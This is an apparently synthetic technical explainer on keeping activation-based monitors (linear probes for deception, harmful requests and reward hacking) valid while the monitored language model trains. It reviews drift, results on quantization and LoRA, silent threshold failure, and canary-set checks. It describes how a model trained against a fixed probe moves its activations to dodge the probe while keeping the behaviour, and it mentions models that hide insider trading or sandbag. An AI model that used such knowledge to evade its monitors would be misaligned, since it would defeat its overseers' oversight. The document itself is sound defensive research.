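# Keeping internal monitors valid while the monitored network trains

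## What is an internal monitor, and why can training break it?

An internal monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a neural network as the network runs, and raises an alarm when they match a pattern its operators want to catch. The pattern might be deception, harmful content or reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring). A content filter does a similar job, but reads only the text that goes into a language model and comes out of it. Looking inside is useful because output can look benign when the computation behind it is not. The usual kind of monitor also needs only a few thousand multiplications for each fragment of text, while a second language model acting as a guard needs billions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that such monitors already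 guard user-facing models against misuse.

People fit a monitor to one version of a network, but the network changes when its developers fine-tune it, run more reinforcement learning, or continue its existing training. The monitor still produces scores, which look ordinary even when they no longer track anything. A stale monitor is one that has lost accuracy because the network changed after the fitting.

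### Activations, checkpoints and the linear probe

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. The vector after a given layer is the activation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

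Each layer's computation depends on the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training changes in small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of training. The same sentence produces different activations at different checkpoints, and this change, sometimes slight and sometimes not, is called representation drift.

A probe is a small classifier on these activations, and the standard one is linear. Call the activation at the chosen layer *h*. The probe has one weight for each number in *h*, collected in a vector *w*, and an offset *b*. Its score is

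z = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

and the alarm goes off when z passes a threshold. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary through a space of 4,096 dimensions, and z is the distance of *h* from that boundary, counted positive on one side and negative on the other, times the length of *w*. So the probe sees only how far an activation lies along the direction *w*. The activation can move any distance at right angles to *w* and the score will not change.

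*w* and *b* are usually found by logistic regression. Researchers run texts with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, through the network with its weights held fixed, and record the activations. Logistic regression converts each score into a probability that the answer is deceptive, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It then chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the sum of −log p over the deceptive examples and −log(1 − p) over the honest ones, generally with a penalty that keeps *w* small. This optimisation is easy because every local minimum is also a global minimum. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) puts the number of labelled examples needed at a few hundred.

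The monitor's designer also has to choose which tokens and which layer to read, and these choices are a little arbitrary. Tsatsos averages the activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt, while Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses only the last token. Tsatsos tried every layer and kept the one that best separated the classes. For Llama-3.1-8B, that layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts were in the training set.

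### How to measure whether the alarm works

Suppose four deceptive answers score 3.1, 2.0, 1.2 and −0.4, and five honest answers score 1.5, 0.3, −0.8, −1.1 and −2.0. With the threshold at 1.0, three of the four deceptive answers trigger the alarm, a true-positive rate of 75%. One of the five honest answers also triggers it, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 1.8 lowers the false-positive rate to 0%, but it also lowers the true-positive rate to 50%. The monitor's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

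AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here, pairing each deceptive answer with each honest one gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The deceptive answer scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

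A monitor can stop firing even though its AUROC is still good. Suppose the network trains a little further and every score falls by 2.5. The order of the nine answers doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.85. But the highest score is now 0.6 and the threshold is still 1.0, so the monitor never fires.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the reference point for deception. It studied a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and trained probes on two simple datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other containing responses to short role-playing scenarios. It then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including cases where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give 1% false positives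 on ordinary chat, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

Those numbers are very good, but the paper still concludes that they are insufficient for a robust defence. One possible reason is that false alarms would far outnumber real detections when deception is rare. If a million responses contain a hundred deceptive ones, a monitor at that operating point catches at least 95 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. A fixed model is also easier to monitor than one that is still training, because the probe reads the same network that produced its training activations, with no training step in between.

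### Why nobody can write the probe down in advance

Nothing in training makes the 1,207th number in the activation represent "deception" in every network, so we can't expect a single *w* to work for all of them.

If we apply one rotation R to every activation h at some layer of a trained network, and undo R in the weights that read from that layer, the outputs don't change, so the training objective doesn't favour either version. (In real networks, components such as normalisation somewhat restrict which rotations are possible.) But a probe that reads the direction *w* is now wrong. Since w·h = (Rw)·(Rh), it should now read Rw, and the old *w* picks up some other mixture of features. A training run can end up with any of many equivalent versions, depending on accidents such as the random starting weights and the order of the data.

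Experiments support this. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained image autoencoders five times each from different random seeds. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a vector with one half (the encoder) and rebuilds the picture with the other (the decoder). Pairing an encoder with its own decoder gave a mean squared error of about 1.6, averaged over four datasets. Pairing it with the decoder from another run gave an error of about 100. The angles between the vectors for different pictures were nearly the same in every run, so the networks had learned much the same thing but encoded it differently. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) compares this to languages that have different words for the same concept.

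Stable behaviour across training seeds is not evidence that a language model's internal coordinates are also stable. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes, found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But when Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, moved probes between small language models trained from different seeds, the probes did no better than chance for any of the six pairs.

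A probe is specific to one layer of one network, because a concept's direction changes even between layers of the same network. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracks concepts across layers and finds that a concept's direction turns sharply over the layers where the concept forms. The average cosine between the directions at the start and end of those layers is 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees.

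An internal monitor is also fitted to the network at one point in training. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed the directions of individual concepts through the pretraining of models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The directions kept turning after the concepts were recognisably in place, and settled only late in training. Their analysis also helps explain why this movement is easy to miss. If the learning rate is η, the gradient never exceeds G, and a unit change in the weights moves an activation by at most L, then one training step moves the activation by at most ηLG, which can be tiny. Over T steps, the activation can move by up to TηLG, and T may be many thousands, so small updates can together break a monitor without any one of them standing out.

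### Three causes of failure

A probe can stop working in at least three ways that need different repairs, though people tend to talk about them as one event.

Representation drift is the simplest case. The text and its correct label stay the same, but the activation moves from *h* to *h* + δ, which changes the score from z to z + w·δ. If w·δ is about equal for all texts, every score shifts together, as in the example above, and the threshold is wrong but the AUROC is intact. If w·δ differs from text to text, positive and negative examples can start to overlap, which also lowers the AUROC. If δ is perpendicular to *w*, the score doesn't change.

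This is why the amount of drift doesn't reliably predict how much a probe degrades. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions the developers had fine-tuned. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In Dingeto's small models, by contrast, 1,500 further training steps reduced probe performance nearly to chance. In most measured cases, drift moves the signal without erasing it, so a new probe trained on the new activations can recover it.

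New forms of behaviour are a separate problem because they can arise even when the network's treatment of the old examples hasn't changed. A probe learns whatever distinguishes the positives from the negatives in its training data, which may be narrower than what its makers wanted it to detect. Tsatsos cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which probes for malicious requests relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words. Simple word counts did as well as the probes, and both failed on new distributions of text. To prevent this, Tsatsos trained probes on prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and safe examples, such as the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" On a fresh set of prompts, these probes still flagged 29–42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful.

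Such failures can occur even if the network isn't trained further. They are not inevitable: Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes generalised from simple instructions to concealed insider trading with little loss. But training makes new behaviour more likely. A model that used to deceive by stating falsehoods might learn to deceive by leaving things out, and a probe fitted only on false statements may not detect omissions. Refitting the probe on the old examples corrects for drift but doesn't solve this problem, because those examples don't include omissions.

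The third cause is training that rewards low monitor scores. Developers may want this because the monitor detects behaviour they want to remove. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an example. The network generates an answer, the probe scores each token, and training adds a penalty of max(0, 1 + z) per token, where z is the token's score. The penalty is zero once every score is −1 or lower, whatever the answer says. The network can therefore avoid it either by giving up the unwanted behaviour or by keeping the behaviour and shifting its activations to the other side of the probe's boundary. When the probe was held fixed, the network did the latter.

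That route is short because the gradient of z with respect to *h* is *w* itself, so each update from a penalty on z pushes activations along the one direction in which the probe can be fooled. By contrast, a random displacement in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given *w* (one over the square root of 4,096). Ordinary drift is not random in this sense, but nothing directs it along *w*. The same pressure can arise without a gradient through the probe, such as when the score lowers a reward in reinforcement learning, when it decides which of two answers is preferred in preference data, or when a developer compares checkpoints and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms.

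A single training run can involve all three. For example, a model might be trained on programming tasks with reinforcement learning, using a reward that penalises it when a probe detects reward hacking. Its internal representations will drift, it may discover hacks that nobody has labelled, and the reward will favour changes that hide known hacks from the probe.

### Five arrangements

Operators can use any of five basic arrangements, or combine them. A frozen probe keeps the weights and threshold it had when it was fitted on an earlier checkpoint. In a scheduled refit, operators fit the probe again at chosen intervals, using the current network's activations. A co-trained probe supplies scores that are used to train the network, and is itself updated after every network update or every few. A group of probes reads the same network, and a rule combines their scores, for instance by raising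 an alarm if any one score crosses its threshold. A held-out monitor also reads the activations, but its scores never influence the network's training or the choice of a checkpoint.

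## How long does a probe that is never updated keep working?

A frozen probe can keep working through more than a million training steps or fail within 1,500, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how long it will last. The kind of update, the property the probe detects and the token it reads all matter more. This assumes that training doesn't use the probe's score, so any loss of accuracy is a side effect of the network learning something else.

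### Quantization and LoRA

Quantization reduces the memory a network needs by storing its weights less precisely. A weight usually takes up 16 bits. 4-bit quantization replaces each weight with one of 16 values, which are set by a scaling factor shared across a block of weights. The network learns nothing new in the process, and designers try to keep its outputs the same.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training far fewer weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W (about 16.8 million weights), LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction BA, so the layer computes (W + BA)x. With B at 4,096 × 16 and A at 16 × 4,096, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W contains. This correction has rank 16, so it can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, but training chooses those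 directions, and the effects of many layers add up in the residual stream. An operator can keep the correction as a separate adapter or merge it into W. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized network.

Duan tested twelve updates on two instruction-tuned models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Five were quantization methods. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instruction following, for refusing unsafe requests and for rewriting text to remove personal information. Three were merged versions of those adapters, and the last was a QLoRA adapter for safety.

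Duan tested four monitors. Three detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and the fourth, a refusal monitor, separated unsafe prompts from safe prompts that resemble them. For each model and monitor, Duan fitted five linear probes at each of six layers, each on a different random sample of the training data, and then froze them. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample is one cell. Duan planned 2,880 cells but had only 2,520, because three of the quantization methods had no public Gemma version. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable.

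| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
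| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantization methods, 16 of 840 cells had a big drop, about 2%. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the operator serves them. QLoRA did more harm than LoRA even though 4-bit rounding alone did little, and Duan suspects the combination of training and rounding. But the only QLoRA adapter was a safety adapter, while the LoRA figure averages over three different training goals, so some of the difference may come from the goal.

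According to Duan, the split occurs because quantization methods are designed to preserve what the network computes, whereas fine-tuning can move its internal coordinates. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation fits the geometry of a linear probe, since rounding errors probably point in no particular direction and so barely change the probe's score.

The 2,520 cells are far from independent, because the five probes at a layer share most of their training data and a merged adapter is the same update as a separate one. The 43% for LoRA rests on six fine-tuned networks, three for each model. Duan also retrained the safety adapter from different random seeds and got similar damage, with median changes in AUROC differing by at most 0.024. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to believe, and it appears in both models and in a follow-up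 by Bakker and Louizos on Qwen2.5 models. The 43% figure is a much less reliable forecast for other models and training sets.

### Why some properties outlast others

Some of Duan's four monitors degraded far more often than others. Over all twelve updates, big drops affected 57% of the privacy cells, 36% of the harmfulness cells, 21% of the high-stakes cells and 8% of the refusal cells. These averages include quantization, which accounts for a third of the cells but only 16 of the 768 big drops. At least 344 of the 420 privacy cells that involved fine-tuning (82%) must therefore have had a big drop, compared with at most 12% of the equivalent refusal cells.

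AUROC exaggerates the gap somewhat. The refusal probes started at a median of 0.993, where the two classes barely overlap and can move closer together before the ranking suffers much. The privacy probes started at 0.848 and had no such margin. A measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime") corrects for this. It is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, then

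AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Converting Duan's medians with this formula gives a loss of about 31% of d′ for privacy and 8% for refusal. So the privacy probes were more fragile by a factor of roughly four, whereas the raw changes in AUROC (−0.089 and −0.005) suggest a factor of seventeen.

Duan offers two reasons why the privacy monitor was weak. First, it detects something narrow, whether otherwise similar text contains actual personal details, and the network may encode such details along minor directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model on text containing personal information. But training on the monitored behaviour isn't enough to break a probe, since the refusal monitor held up best even though the safety adapters retrained refusal.

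That good result may not carry over to other models. Duan built the refusal monitor from XSTest, the prompt set that Tsatsos also trained on. Bakker and Louizos also fitted probes to XSTest, and on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.10 after LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals.

### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

When a frozen probe fails, the network may still encode the property along a new direction, or it may no longer encode it in a linearly readable form. Researchers can distinguish these cases by fitting a new probe to labelled activations from the updated network. If the frozen probe's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and a new probe reaches 0.89, refitting has recovered 90% of the loss.

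Duan ran this test on 42 cells and found a median recovery of 98%, so in most of them the signal had moved but could still be read. Duan could also repair stale probes without new labels. However, some cells may have had much lower recovery than the median, and the 42 cells are a small part of the benchmark.

The information must also have survived training in Dingeto's small models, even though their probes fell nearly to chance. A linear map with an offset, fitted between the new activations and the old ones, restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases, and such a map can't create information. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the activation space had also stretched or sheared. Comparing the angles of two directions would miss that part of the drift.

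*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) examines a reinforcement-learning run in which refitting worked less well. The network was a 7-billion-parameter model from the open Olmo 3 family, trained on programming problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The prompt listed several names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about which task belonged to one of the names. The probe, which was unrelated to safety, had to identify that task from the activation at the last token, choosing among 25 candidates.

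The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, dropping at every checkpoint sampled. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the 15 points lost.

This is evidence that refitting can't always fix a stale probe, but it doesn't prove that the network lost the information. The network might have started encoding the pairing in a way that a linear probe reads poorly, or the new probe might have needed more examples. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that the comparison doesn't separate rotation from information loss, and elsewhere in the paper a refitted probe shows no detectable trend over 2,400 steps of the same kind of training. One run with one non-safety property can't settle the question, but it is the closest published case to a monitor on a model in the middle of reinforcement learning,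 and its result looks worse than Duan's.

A longer training run might also erase information that a shorter one would only move within the network. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but they could still interpret them in context and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

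The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate η. When every step pushes in the same direction, T steps cover a distance proportional to ηT, so the time to change behaviour scales as 1/η. Random noise in the steps partly cancels out and covers only about η√T, so the slow erosion takes time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to change behaviour and quadruples the time the erosion takes. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, made the erosion happen sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented it.

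This result concerns how long a property remains readable, not how long a frozen probe can read it. Luo and colleagues compared the activations for two equivalent inputs at the same checkpoint. If the whole activation space rotated during training, both activations would rotate together and the comparison would not change, but an old probe would point in the wrong direction. Frozen probes can therefore fail long before the slow erosion starts, as they did in Duan's LoRA cells.

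Sometimes a probe's accuracy falls because the network's answers have changed. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to give them new beliefs and habits. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated invented companies and drugs as real. A truth probe fitted to the original Qwen3-14B and then frozen separated statements about real and fictional things with an AUROC of 0.84 before this training and 0.65 after it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

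The labels in this test record what is true in the world. If the network now half believes that an invented company is real, a probe that correctly reports this is still marked wrong. Qwen had become much worse at telling real things from made-up ones when asked directly. But so had Llama, with little effect on the probe's ranking, so a change of belief can't be the full explanation. The distinction between a changed belief and a failed probe matters for a deception monitor, because a false statement is a lie only if the network represents it as false.

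### Longer lives, and where the probe reads

The longest-lasting probe on record reads a model's activations on a question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* to estimate benchmark scores during pretraining without running the benchmarks. When they fitted it to Olmo 3 7B after 200,000 steps, its AUROC was 0.764. At the end of pretraining, more than 1.2 million steps later, its AUROC was still 0.751, only slightly below the 0.778 of a probe fitted at 1.4 million steps. On another model, Apertus-8B, the AUROC of a probe fitted at 400,000 steps fell from 0.781 to 0.743 over the next 2.2 million steps.

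This probe is a small transformer that takes in activations from many layers, unlike the usual linear probe. Linear probes averaged only 0.58 on the same task, so the experiment can't show whether a linear probe would have lasted as long. The property it predicts may also be unusually stable. Hard questions tend to remain hard, so a probe that had learned to recognise difficulty from the wording would degrade slowly however the network changed internally. A LoRA-based probe, which depends on the network's own weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same stretch of Olmo's training.

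Even the durable probe ranked questions better than it estimated the success rate. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the model's weights, the model's success rate fell from 50% to 29%. The probe kept an AUROC of 0.76 but predicted a success rate of 46%.

Linear probes can keep working after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) fitted probes to base models' answers about people and other entities. These probes often worked on the instruction-tuned versions too, including for questions those versions refuse to answer. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests also kept nearly all of their AUROC, despite rotations of up to 35 degrees.

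Tsatsos's data also show why such a large rotation can hurt a probe so little. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds and the direction between them turned by an angle θ, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the d′ available in the new model. At 30 degrees it would keep 87%, so the loss would be mild. The probes on the four distilled models (base models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning) kept between 88% and 98%, more than the angle predicts in every case. Part of the rotation probably went into directions at right angles to *w*, which don't affect the probe's score.

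Although the frozen probes' AUROC did not change, probes fitted to the newer models scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher, because the newer models separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models did.

Tsatsos's good results and Duan's poor ones may differ partly because their probes read different tokens. Tsatsos's probe read eight tokens of the user's own words, taken from plain prompts, while Duan's read a single token at the end of the chat format, where the model begins its reply. In a smaller check of 12 cells, Duan also tried probes that read the response. Their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

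In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared the two positions directly. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, and fitted probes to make the same distinction. Laubrock then moved the probes between the base and post-trained versions, in both directions, and measured how much d′ they lost relative to a probe fitted and tested on the same version.

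The average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth at the tokens of the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. For a probe with a d′ of 2.0, a loss of 0.15 lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90, and a loss of 1.0 lowers it to 0.76.

This seems to happen because the network reads the text first and forms its answer at the end, and post-training mostly changed how the later positions use what the network has already read. Refitting the probes also failed to recover some of the loss at the last token. In four of the six model families, probes newly fitted to the post-trained model did worse at that token than probes on the base model had, by about 0.4 to 0.9 of d′ on at least one set of texts.

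Laubrock's test was easier on frozen probes than real use would be, because it rescaled the activations with each model's own averages and spreads. This removes any shift that affects all texts equally. Many of the text-token probes also had the highest d′ the test could register, so small losses would not have shown. The results on short chat messages don't have that problem, and the largest loss in d′ for any model there was still only 0.16.

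### When a frozen probe is a reasonable choice

Quantization is the only update after which an operator can expect a frozen probe to keep working, and a quick check is enough to catch the rare exception. After instruction tuning or distillation, a probe for a broad property such as harmfulness has a good chance of still working if it reads the prompt tokens. LoRA fine-tuning is riskier. It made about one in seven probes unusable in Duan's benchmark, and probes for narrow properties such as personal information are even more likely to fail.

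Deception and reward hacking are harder to monitor because the evidence often appears only once the model starts to answer, so the monitor has to read positions in the answer, which are less stable. No published experiment has followed a frozen probe for either one from checkpoint to checkpoint through a long training run. The closest experiments tracked task success, name-and-task pairs and facts in synthetic stories, and their results range from almost no loss to near-total failure. Duan and Tsatsos tested safety monitors, but only before and after an update, so their results can't show when during training a probe begins to fail.

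## How can a monitor fail silently, and which checks reveal it?

Suppose a monitor's scores for benign and harmful responses are normally distributed, with means of 0 and 4 respectively and a standard deviation of 1 for each. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33, where the monitor flags 1% of benign responses and 95% of harmful ones. A training update then lowers every score by 1. The monitor now flags 0.04% of benign responses and 75% of harmful ones, but its AUROC is still 0.998.

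This monitor misses more harmful responses after the update, but to the operator it would seem to have improved. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, it raised 194 alarms before the update, of which 95 were genuine. Afterwards it raises 79, of which 75 are genuine. Anyone reviewing the alarms would see the share of genuine ones rise from 49% to 95%. They wouldn't see the number of missed harmful responses rise from 5 to 25, because nobody reviews responses that raise no alarm. A shift of the same size in the other direction would be easy to notice, since it would cause about 900 false alarms instead of 99.

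### What real updates do to a fixed threshold

Updates to public models do move scores in this way. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted linear probes for harmful prompts to one version of a model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the next version. They studied 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates again on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 cases.

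In 11 of the 18, the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, and none met Duan's criteria for a stale probe (a fall of at least 0.05, or a final AUROC below 0.70). Some of the cases were:

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
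| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.06 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise in the false-positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.) Detection also rose, as it did in all ten cases where false positives at least doubled, so the problem was extra false alarms.

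The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 is the dangerous kind, because the probe lost half its detections while false alarms nearly vanished. If all the scores fell by a little under one standard deviation, the result would be roughly these figures. This is only one case, and v0.2 also changed how the model encodes word positions, so it can't show how often updates make a monitor miss what it should detect.

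Eight of the nine cases that started from a base model had a large change, compared with three of the nine that started later in post-training, one of which also began with a base model. This doesn't prove that later updates are safer, because Shire and Kim fed the updated models in the first group raw text without their usual chat format, which may account for some of the difference. The choice of token also matters. In the later group, when they read the last token of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's words, the two cases of doubled false positives disappeared and two new cases of halved false positives appeared, although they also reselected the layer.

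The same shift in scores raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. If benign scores are normally distributed and rise by half a standard deviation, a 1% false-positive rate becomes 3.4%, or 3.4 times as high, while a 5% rate becomes 12.6%, or about 2.5 times as high. In Shire and Kim's data, five of the 11 large changes fell below a factor of two when the target false-positive rate was 5%.

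Very little training can make the threshold miss its target false-positive rate. In the same study, LoRA adapters were trained on Mistral-7B v0.1 for 25, 100 and 400 steps. With a dataset of safety preferences, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps and about 10 times after 100. With a general instruction dataset, it was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps and 1.4 times after 100.

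### Estimating the false-positive rate from stored prompts

An operator who keeps the benign prompts that originally set the threshold can run them through the new model and compare the scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update, μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities after it, and T the threshold. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate has changed by a factor of about

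G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

Shire and Kim average G over five probes fitted to different samples of the training data, and raise an alarm if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the opening example, μ falls from 0 to −1, so G is about 0.04, which triggers the alarm.

The formula includes the spread because it often changes along with the mean. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 2.33 rises from 1% to 6%. Shire and Kim registered 63 cases in advance. The changes in mean and spread together accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of these cases, compared with 73% for the change in mean alone.

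In a test on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the check flagged 91.8% of those where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria raised no false alarms but flagged 1.9% of the damaged combinations. The 156 combinations come from only seven updates, so they are not independent tests. But the result was similar on the LoRA adapters, where the check flagged 95.9% of the damaged layers and the AUROC rule flagged 4.3%.

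Counting the stored prompts that cross the threshold works about as well, flagging 0.936 and clearing 0.886. The count is noisy because only about ten of 1,000 benign prompts lie above a 1% threshold, and chance can easily produce anything from four to 16. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores but relies on the upper tail being roughly normal.

More general measures of change were less useful. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects any difference between two distributions, flagged 0.966 of the damaged combinations but cleared only 0.543 of the others. Centred kernel alignment compares how two networks arrange the same inputs, and equals 1 when the arrangements differ at most in rotation and scale. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B it was at least 0.993 at every layer, even though the probe's false-positive rate tripled.

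A monitor's confidence is also a poor check on whether it still works. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated drift by adding noise to the activations that a toxicity classifier reads. AUROC fell to chance, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. A logistic classifier is confident whenever a score is far from the decision boundary, and noise pushes many scores across the boundary without bringing them closer to it.

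Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused the collapse as 2% of the activation's length. But their formula for Gaussian noise applies the 2% to each coordinate, which over roughly 900 coordinates adds up to about 60% of the length. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that tiny drifts destroy classifiers, but the problem with confidence doesn't depend on the size of the drift.

More fundamentally, the estimated-rate check is limited because it uses only benign scores. Suppose that in the opening example the benign scores stay the same and the average harmful score falls from 4 to 2.5. Detection then drops by two-fifths, from 95% to 57%. The estimated-rate check would still pass the monitor because G stays at exactly 1, and Duan's criteria would pass it because AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.96.

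Duan found losses of this kind by also measuring the share of positives that each probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate. For the high-stakes monitor, this share fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points across all updates, while AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014. AUROC averages over every threshold, and a 1% false-positive rate is at the far end of that range, where a small overlap between the classes makes the probe miss many positives. An operator needs stored examples of harmful text to find such losses.

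### When alarms become rarer

Suppose a model is training on programming tasks with reinforcement learning, and a reward-hacking monitor that used to flag 18.8% of its answers now flags 4.8%. The model may have stopped hacking, or the monitor may have stopped noticing. If π is the share of answers that are hacks, t the monitor's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate, the share of answers that raise an alarm is

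a = πt + (1 − π)f.

With π = 20%, t = 90% and f = 1%, this gives the original 18.8%. The new figure would result if the model now hacked in 4.3% of its answers and the monitor were unchanged, but also if the model still hacked in 20% of them and the monitor now caught only 20% of hacks. The operator therefore has to measure t, f or π separately, and there are four practical ways to do so.

#### Canary sets

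A canary set is a stored collection of examples with known labels that the operator re-scores after each update. It gives t and f directly, and with those the operator can estimate the current rate of hacking from the alarms:

π = (a − f)/(t − f).

If the canaries give t = 20%, the estimate for the example is 20% hacking. If they give 90%, it is 4.3%.

Recording each canary's score, as well as whether it triggers the alarm, helps reveal small shifts. If all harmful scores in the opening example fell by 0.3, detection would drop only from 95% to 91%, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 canaries. The average score of the same 100 texts would fall by 0.3, which is unambiguous.

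In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a reward-hacking monitor for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by training a small transformer on the model's activations for synthetic examples. They then used the monitor to guide reinforcement learning, and hacking stayed near zero. To check that the monitor had not just stopped detecting hacks, they replayed 553 labelled responses, including hacks from a model trained without this guidance, through the untrained model and through the checkpoints after 360 and 720 steps. Reassuringly, frozen monitors still fired on the hacks.

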